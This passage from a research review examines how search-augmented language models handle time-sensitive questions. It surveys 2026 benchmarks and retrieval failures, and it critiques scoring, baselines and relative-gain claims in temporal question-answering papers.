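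Dates are poor keywords because a page can mention a year for any reason, so matching the year often finds the wrong page. *TimelyRAG* (2026) tests searches over documents that change and overlap. In its tests, adding the date to the query lowered BM25's ranking score from 0.209 to 0.149. Removing documents from the wrong period, with the correct periods known in advance, raised the score to 0.332.

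*Q-TIE* (2026) reports that search models that combine meaning and time in one representation often rank documents from the wrong period highly. This agrees with the database results. The paper's method instead extracts a start and end date from the question and scores dates separately from meaning.

A method like this needs a time expression in the question. In *TEMPS*, Hassani and colleagues defer unstated dates and reasoning about events to future work. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) sorts questions into current, historical and timeless ones before searching. This helps decide whether a recent page is better, but it does not supply an anchor's date.

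Questions that need evidence from several periods are even harder. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 1,730 such questions for *TEMPO*, divided them into 3,976 steps and matched documents to each step. The best of 12 search systems scored 32.0 out of 100 for ranking, and its top ten results covered 71.4% of the required periods.

### How often assistants with web search are wrong

In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the best model with web search still hallucinated about 30% of the time, a widely reported figure. The 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and are not specifically about time. Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims.

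Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 30.2% with search and 60.0% without. Outside programming, the rate is the share of checkable claims whose source does not exist or does not support what the model wrote, not the share of answers that are entirely wrong. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with missing or wrong sources from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still contained something the source did not support. A model makes the same kind of error when it cites a real article about a visit to Iraq but gives the wrong day for the visit.

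*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes closer to multi-step time questions. Each of its 335 questions has several clues, and at least one depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. One question describes a report as published about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America, so the eclipse is an anchor event.

Eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, with GPT-5.4 the highest. They scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, an older test whose facts do not have to be recent. People solved about the same share of both tests, 31% and 30%. The models did better on BrowseComp partly because they already knew some of the answers. Without search, they all scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. The scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from dates, since every question also involves obscure facts and a long search.

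In a related experiment, the researchers removed every page that supported the correct answer but left the search tool working. Six models averaged 6.2% accuracy, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. The misleading search results led them to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

### Finding the right page and still getting it wrong

Leading models often find the evidence they need but still give a wrong answer. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions whose answers change over time. The best result was GPT-5.4's 70.1% with search, up from 48.6% without it.

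To find the cause of each failure, they first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again with only the right pages, and again with the other pages added. If it succeeded with only the right pages but failed with the others added, the other pages had misled it. Of the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved an error in using the evidence. A bad query or search was involved in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. One failure can count in both groups.

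These percentages rest on few cases. They and the published significance tests are consistent with 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the test marked 43 of GPT-5.4's answers and 51 of Gemini's as wrong. Hu and colleagues excluded cases in which the reference answer was out of date or the marking was wrong, which probably explains most of the 25 other answers for each model. If it explains all of them, GPT-5.4's real accuracy was nearer 88% than 70%.

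*Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026) argues instead that search is the main bottleneck for time questions. Both views can be right for different systems. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With Tavily, another search service, it scored only 41.0%, lower than with no search. Errors in using evidence became prominent only when the search was good.

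Hu and colleagues then gave smaller models fixed sets of pages, so search could not affect the results. In one example, an old page lists two sound engineers as tied with four Album of the Year wins each, which was true until February 2024. A newer page gives the record among artists, which answers a different question. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's scores when it answered directly and when a separate step first judged each page and removed the bad ones.

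| Pages supplied | Direct answer | After judging each page |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right pages | 70.8% | – |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and pages with false facts | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, since the model could usually pick the newest page. It did much worse when the newest page was wrong. Judging the pages first helped only when some of them were fake. Hu and colleagues also tried extracting each page's claim, date and source into a record and comparing the records, a method that depends on accurate dates. For GPT-5.4 mini, this scored at most 1.3 points higher than answering directly, and 7.7 points lower when fake pages were included.

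Some errors happen because the model does not open the page. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Across seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% when it had opened and cited one. The two groups of questions may differ, so this does not prove that reading the page helps. A more direct test on 50 claims about sport does show a benefit. Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page among search results, and never when the same page was in the prompt.

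### Date filters on the web

An assistant could handle "before" and "after" much as a database system does if a search engine could return only facts from before or after a given date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the Google and DuckDuckGo filters that are supposed to return only pages from before a cutoff date. It used about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, with the day each question opened as the cutoff.

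About a third of the pages contained later information (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. A language model made these judgements and agreed exactly with human annotators on 76.1% of a sample, so the figures are approximate, but the examples are clear. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 had updates through 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Some pages revealed the outcome by leaving something out, such as a timeline up to 2025 that didn't include a US-Iran war.

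Even a date filter that works correctly can mislead an assistant on multi-step questions. Unlike a database, which stores the date of the event, a search engine filters by the date of the page. Suppose an assistant learns that the Danish Ministry visited Iraq on 5 January 2006 and searches for pages published after that day. An article from 10 January about Evan Bayh's trip passes the filter, although he went on 4 January. For a "before" question, the filter can remove the best source, such as a history written years later. The assistant still has to find the date of each event in the text and compare it with the anchor event's date.

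### Which database findings carry over

Three findings from databases also hold for text. Models do far better when given the right facts than when working from memory, searching by meaning handles dates badly, and extra material can lower scores. Dumitru and colleagues found that a single irrelevant infobox lowered scores, and that infoboxes a search had picked as similar lowered them more than random ones did.

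The large gain from splitting a question has not been reproduced on text, mostly because nobody has tested it under the same conditions. *AdapTime* put the document in the prompt, and the infobox questions rarely need a second search. A fair test would use questions that require finding an event's date in one article and a later event in another, then compare scores with and without splitting. The web tests include some questions like this but do not report separate scores for them.

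These studies also do not compare a fixed workflow with an agent on dated text. *Let the Agent Search* made that comparison only on databases. MultiTQ would suit such an experiment because its facts come from news reports. Researchers could give the same questions to a system that searches the original articles, and the drop in score would show how much the current results depend on having the dates already extracted.

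## What the benchmark scores can and cannot show

Because there is so little evidence from text, the case for the two remedies rests mainly on three sets of database questions: MultiTQ, TimeQuestions and TimelineKGQA. Researchers score all three with Hits@1 and usually compare their results with figures from earlier papers. Both practices introduce errors, some as large as the gains the papers report.

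### One score for different errors

Hits@1 counts an invented visit, a failed search and a correct date in the wrong format as the same error. Qian and colleagues describe a question that asks for a month and has the reference answer "2012-05". GPT-4o often answered such questions with "May", and the scorer marked this wrong.

The format seems to have cost GPT-4o a great deal. The table gives MultiTQ scores by type of answer.

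| System | Model that writes the answer | Names | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan of Knowledge* | Llama 2 7B, trained on MultiTQ | 69.6% | 96.2% |
| *Plan of Knowledge* | GPT-4o, no extra training | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| *TCC-RAG* | GPT-4o mini, no extra training | 76.7% | 92.3% |

GPT-4o almost matched the trained Llama 2 on names but scored 33.9 points lower on dates. About 31% of the test answers are dates, so they account for roughly 10.6 of the 11.9 points between the two models' overall scores. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, did far better on dates in *TCC-RAG*, where the prompt specifies how to write a year, a month and a day. In *Plan of Knowledge*, the only instruction on format is to keep the answer "as simple as possible". Much of Llama 2's gain from training therefore probably came from learning the expected date format, which is weak evidence about its reasoning.

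The time accuracy measure in TDBench, which marks the dates a model relied on, is better at showing where an answer went wrong.

### Correct answers that score nothing

Gong and colleagues sorted the errors of *RTQA* and found two kinds caused by the test. Sometimes the system gave another name for the right person or body, and the scorer rejected it. Some reference answers read "None", so no system can get those questions right. Gong and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

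The missing answers lower every system's score equally, but the names favor systems that read facts from the database. These systems can copy a label such as "Foreign Affairs (South Korea)", and *TCC-RAG* instructs its model to copy names exactly. A model that answers from memory has never seen the label and might write "the South Korean foreign minister". This difference in naming must account for some of the gap between scores with and without retrieval.

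Same-day ties cause a further problem when a system returns all the tied names, as *TCC-RAG* did for the North Korean question. Hits@1 counts only the first name on the list, so the order of the list decides the score. Zhang and colleagues also report Hits@10, which counts the top ten names. On Multiple questions their system scored 74.6% on Hits@10 and 69.1% on Hits@1. So for about one in 18 Multiple questions, it listed a correct answer but put something else first. Ties explain some of these cases, and ranking errors explain the rest.

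The best-documented fault is in *TimelineKGQA*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) built its two test sets, one from the CronQuestions database and one from ICEWS, with a program that samples facts and turns each into questions. One question asks who played for Burnley F.C. from 1960 to 1968, and the reference answer is Willie Morgan. AT2QA, the agent in *Let the Agent Search*, answered Andy Lochhead, whom the database lists at the club for exactly those years, but the scorer accepts only Morgan.

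The AT2QA team went through its agent's wrong answers on the CronQuestions set by hand.

| Questions | Number in test | Scored as wrong | Of these, actually correct | Official score | Score if these count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2,400 | 406 | 371 | 83.1% | 98.5% |
| Medium | 2,751 | 1,012 | 226 | 63.1% | about 71% |

The team judged its own system and checked only the answers that the scorer had rejected. It also found a few wrong reference answers, and the scorer would have wrongly accepted any answer that matched one of them. Other systems would gain from the same correction, so the scores in the last column are not comparable with other systems' published scores. The team rightly kept the official figures in its main tables.

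*Temp-R1* reports 96.0% on the same simple questions, which looks odd given this fault. At least 15% of them have more than one correct answer, so a system with no hint about which one the test accepts should score lower. The model had trained on questions from the same generator and may have learned which names the generator tends to pick. On the ICEWS set, which it had not trained on, its lead over AT2QA shrank from 12.9 points to 0.7. The scoring rule in its public code could also have raised the score, because it accepts a list that includes the right name.

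### Test questions in the training data

Zhang and colleagues do not say how much the training and test questions in TimeQuestions overlap. They also count 6,970 training questions, while Qian and colleagues count 9,708. Only the larger number fits the total of 16,181 questions that Sun and colleagues list. The smaller number may be what remained after some cleaning, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention any.

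Their rerun of *TimeR4*, which replaced the trained Llama model with DeepSeek-Chat and lowered the score from 78.1% to 61.7%, does not measure the leak either. The swap removed both memorised answers and useful training, but it also brought in a much stronger model. The stronger model should have raised the score, so losing the memorised answers and the training together probably lowered it by more than 16.4 points. The experiment does not show how much of that drop came from each.

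*TimeR4* lost 21 to 22 points on questions with a stated date, questions with an implicit date and ordinal questions, but only 7.6 points on questions whose answer is a date. Dates in TimeQuestions are whole years, which have one usual written form, whereas names have several. The model therefore seems more likely to have lost the expected wording than memorised answers, though an uneven overlap could produce the same pattern.

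*Plan of Knowledge* reports that training raised Llama 2 7B's score on TimeQuestions from 28.9% to 45.8% when the model answered without being given any facts. A model that had memorised test answers could give them without a search, so memorising can explain at most about 17 points of improvement. The same kind of training added 15.4 points on MultiTQ, where nobody has reported an overlap between training and test questions, so memorising probably doesn't explain most of the 17 points. Settling the question would require deleting the overlapping questions from the training set and training the models again.

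### Copied baselines

Rerunning every earlier system, or baseline, is expensive, so most teams copy baseline scores from the papers that first reported them. Each copied score was obtained with whatever model the earlier team used.

On MultiTQ, for instance, Zhang and colleagues ran *TCC-RAG* on a DeepSeek model from September 2025 and compared it with *RTQA*'s published score, which came from a DeepSeek model from March 2025. The newer model may explain part of *TCC-RAG*'s lead, but it can't explain most of the lead on Multiple questions, where *TCC-RAG* beat *RTQA* even with the small Llama 3.1 8B.

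The mismatch is worse on TimelineKGQA. Gong and colleagues ran *RTQA* with GPT-4o mini on its CronQuestions set and scored 29.8%. *Let the Agent Search* compares that figure with AT2QA's 75.4%, which came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference of 45.6 points. On MultiTQ, where the AT2QA team rebuilt *RTQA* with its own model and search tool, the difference was 7.7 points.

Copying scores also preserves mistakes. All five papers that compare these systems on MultiTQ print the same scores for an older system called ARI: 68.0% on Single questions, 21.0% on Multiple and 38.0% overall. Single questions make up 71% of the test, so the first two scores would give about 54% overall, which means at least one of the three is wrong. *Plan of Knowledge* labels the same row of scores "ChatGPT" in one table and "GPT-4o" in another, so readers can't tell which model, working without search, scored 10.2% on MultiTQ.

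Two tables in the same paper also disagree about which TimeQuestions score is for ordinal questions and which is for questions with date answers. The four question types average 83.2%, the published overall score, if the ordinal score is 74.3% and the date-answer score is 84.2%. With those two scores swapped, the average is 81.7%. The system therefore beat *TimeR4* by 9.4 points on ordinal questions, not the 19.3 that the main table suggests, and by 1.2 points on date answers, where the main table shows it behind.

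The choice of baselines matters as much as their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report gains over the best baseline, which in their MultiTQ table is *RTQA*. They leave out three systems that were public by March 2026, although their paper cites work from July.

| System | Overall | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| *RTQA* | 76.5% | 42.4% |
| *Plan of Knowledge* | 77.9% | 40.9% |
| *Temp-R1* | 78.0% | 55.0% |
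| *TCC-RAG* | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| AT2QA, with examples | 88.7% | 75.1% |

With the missing rows restored, *TCC-RAG* is still well ahead of *Plan of Knowledge* and *Temp-R1*, but it trails AT2QA by 4.0 points overall and 6.0 on Multiple questions. AT2QA uses a newer model, so the table doesn't show which of those two methods is better.

### Percentages of different things

An improvement from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 points, or a relative gain of 25%. The usual formula for the relative gain is

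$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{old score}}$$

It makes a small step look large when the old score is low. The table recalculates several published claims.

| Claim | Old score | New score | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan of Knowledge*, TimeQuestions: 6.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 5.1 | 6.5% |
| *Plan of Knowledge*, TimelineKGQA (CronQuestions): 54.2% | 29.8% | 65.1% | 35.3 | 118% |
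| *Plan of Knowledge*, TimelineKGQA (ICEWS): 56.0% | 26.5% | 60.2% | 33.7 | 127% |
| *Temp-R1*, Multiple questions: 19.8% | 45.9% | 55.0% | 9.1 | 19.8% |
| *TCC-RAG*, Multiple questions: 62.97% | 42.4% | 69.1% | 26.7 | 63.0% |
| *RTQA*, complex TimelineKGQA questions: 1400% | 0.9% | 13.5% | 12.6 | 1400% |

Qian and colleagues calculated the 54.2% and 56.0% gains by dividing by their own score instead of the old one. They divided by the old score for the 6.5% gain, so the gains they list together in their introduction are not on the same scale. The error makes their own result look smaller, which suggests that it was an accident. The 9.1 points for *Temp-R1* were probably measured on 160 questions, where chance can move a score of 55% by nearly eight points either way.

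A more serious problem with the 127% and 1400% figures is that they compare two different measures. The old scores of 26.5% and 0.9% come from the baseline that Sun and colleagues published with the dataset. That baseline only searches for facts and does not write answers. Each complex question depends on three facts, and the baseline scores a hit under Hits@1 only if its top three results are exactly those three. Four later papers print the baseline's scores beside the percentage of questions that other systems answered correctly. A system can answer a yes-or-no question correctly without finding all three facts, so the ratio between the two numbers does not show how much better the newer systems are.

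*Plan of Knowledge* also claims a gain of 80.2% on complex CronQuestions items, from *RTQA*'s 13.5% to its own 68.3%. In the same table, GPT-4o scores 37.6% on those questions without search, so the lead over GPT-4o is 30.7 points, compared with 54.8 over *RTQA*.

### Why complex questions can score higher than simple ones

GPT-4o's score of 37.6% is strange because the model correctly answered only 6.9% of the simple questions, which depend on one fact, yet it beat *RTQA*, which could look up the facts.

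| System | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no search | 4.9% | 14.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 6.9% | 13.0% | 37.6% |
| *RTQA* | 60.8% | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| *Plan of Knowledge* | 73.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| AT2QA | 83.1% | 63.1% | 80.3% |

The labels count the facts behind a question, but scores also depend heavily on the form of the answer. Two thirds of the simple questions ask for a start date, an end date, a period or a duration, which a model can hardly guess. Many harder questions ask how several periods relate, such as whether they overlap or how they rank. For these, Sun and colleagues allow yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, which are easier to guess, as well as open ones.

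In the CronQuestions set, 14,000 questions ask about a relation between times, and 21,966 involve arithmetic on the timeline. As these groups are defined, the second consists of the first plus the complex questions that ask for a name, so there are 7,966 of those. The other 8,000 of the set's 15,966 complex questions, about half, ask about a relation between times.

Guessing on that half could raise a model's score far above its score on simple questions. The results on the ICEWS set's complex questions support this reading, since Llama 2 7B scored 32.2% and GPT-4o scored 35.3%. Two models that differ so much in knowledge should not score almost the same unless knowledge matters little.

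Guessing does not fully explain the scores. If GPT-4o got none of the names right, it would have had to answer about 75% of the relation questions correctly to reach 37.6%, more than a coin toss would give. Some answers must be more common than others, or easy to infer from the wording. Relation questions also make up 44% of the medium group, where GPT-4o scored only 13.0%. The complex ones presumably offer fewer choices, but the paper gives no breakdown of answer formats by level.

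*RTQA* probably did badly because of how it produces answers. Gong and colleagues define an answer as a name or a date, and their program extracts one of those from the model's text. This works for MultiTQ, but not for questions whose answer is "yes" or a ranking. The system also has to find three facts to answer a question that another model could get right by guessing, and it ran on a smaller model than GPT-4o. *Plan of Knowledge* scored 68.3%, but its model had trained on the dataset and so had seen the answer formats. *RTQA*'s 13.5% is therefore not evidence that splitting a question or searching makes a model reason worse. Separate scores for names, dates and relations would show how much of each result comes from guessing.

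### Comparisons that hold up

Most of these objections do not apply to removal experiments. The full system and the reduced one normally share the test, the scoring rule and the answering model. A reference answer of "None" lowers both scores equally, and the comparison uses no copied figures. On Multiple questions, *Plan of Knowledge*, *RTQA* and *MemoTime* each lost about 20 points without their splitting step, and *TCC-RAG* lost 56 without its sorted lists. A scoring fault could produce losses like these only if it affected the reduced version far more than the full one.

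Removing part of a system can lower its score by changing the form of its answers. Without retrieval, the prompt no longer contains the database's labels, so *RTQA*'s fall from 76.5% to 7.0% probably overstates how much knowledge the search supplied. Removing a plan or a sorted list is a safer test, because the prompt still contains facts with the right names and date formats.

Overlap between training and test questions, by contrast, shrinks the measured loss from removing a part, because a model that remembers an answer gets the question right with or without that part. The small losses that Qian and colleagues found on TimeQuestions when they removed the plan may therefore be underestimates.

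The other reliable design is to rerun every system with the same model. On TimeQuestions, Zhang and colleagues ran *TCC-RAG*, *RTQA* and *TimeR4* with the same DeepSeek model, without further training, and the systems scored 71.0%, 65.5% and 61.7%. With 3,237 questions, a gap of more than about 2.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 292 questions with an implicit date, *TCC-RAG*'s lead over *RTQA*, 69.4% to 60.1%, is only just larger than chance could produce. *Let the Agent Search* gave a fixed workflow and an agent the same tool, and that comparison is sound for the same reason, although the workflow was not designed for the tool.

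Rankings that combine scores from different papers are much weaker evidence. *Plan of Knowledge* leads *RTQA* on MultiTQ by 1.4 points, but changing the answering model within *Plan of Knowledge* moved its score by 11.9 points, mostly through date answers. *TCC-RAG*'s 26.7-point lead over *RTQA* on Multiple questions is harder to dismiss because nearly all the answers to those questions are names, so date formats can account for little of the gap.
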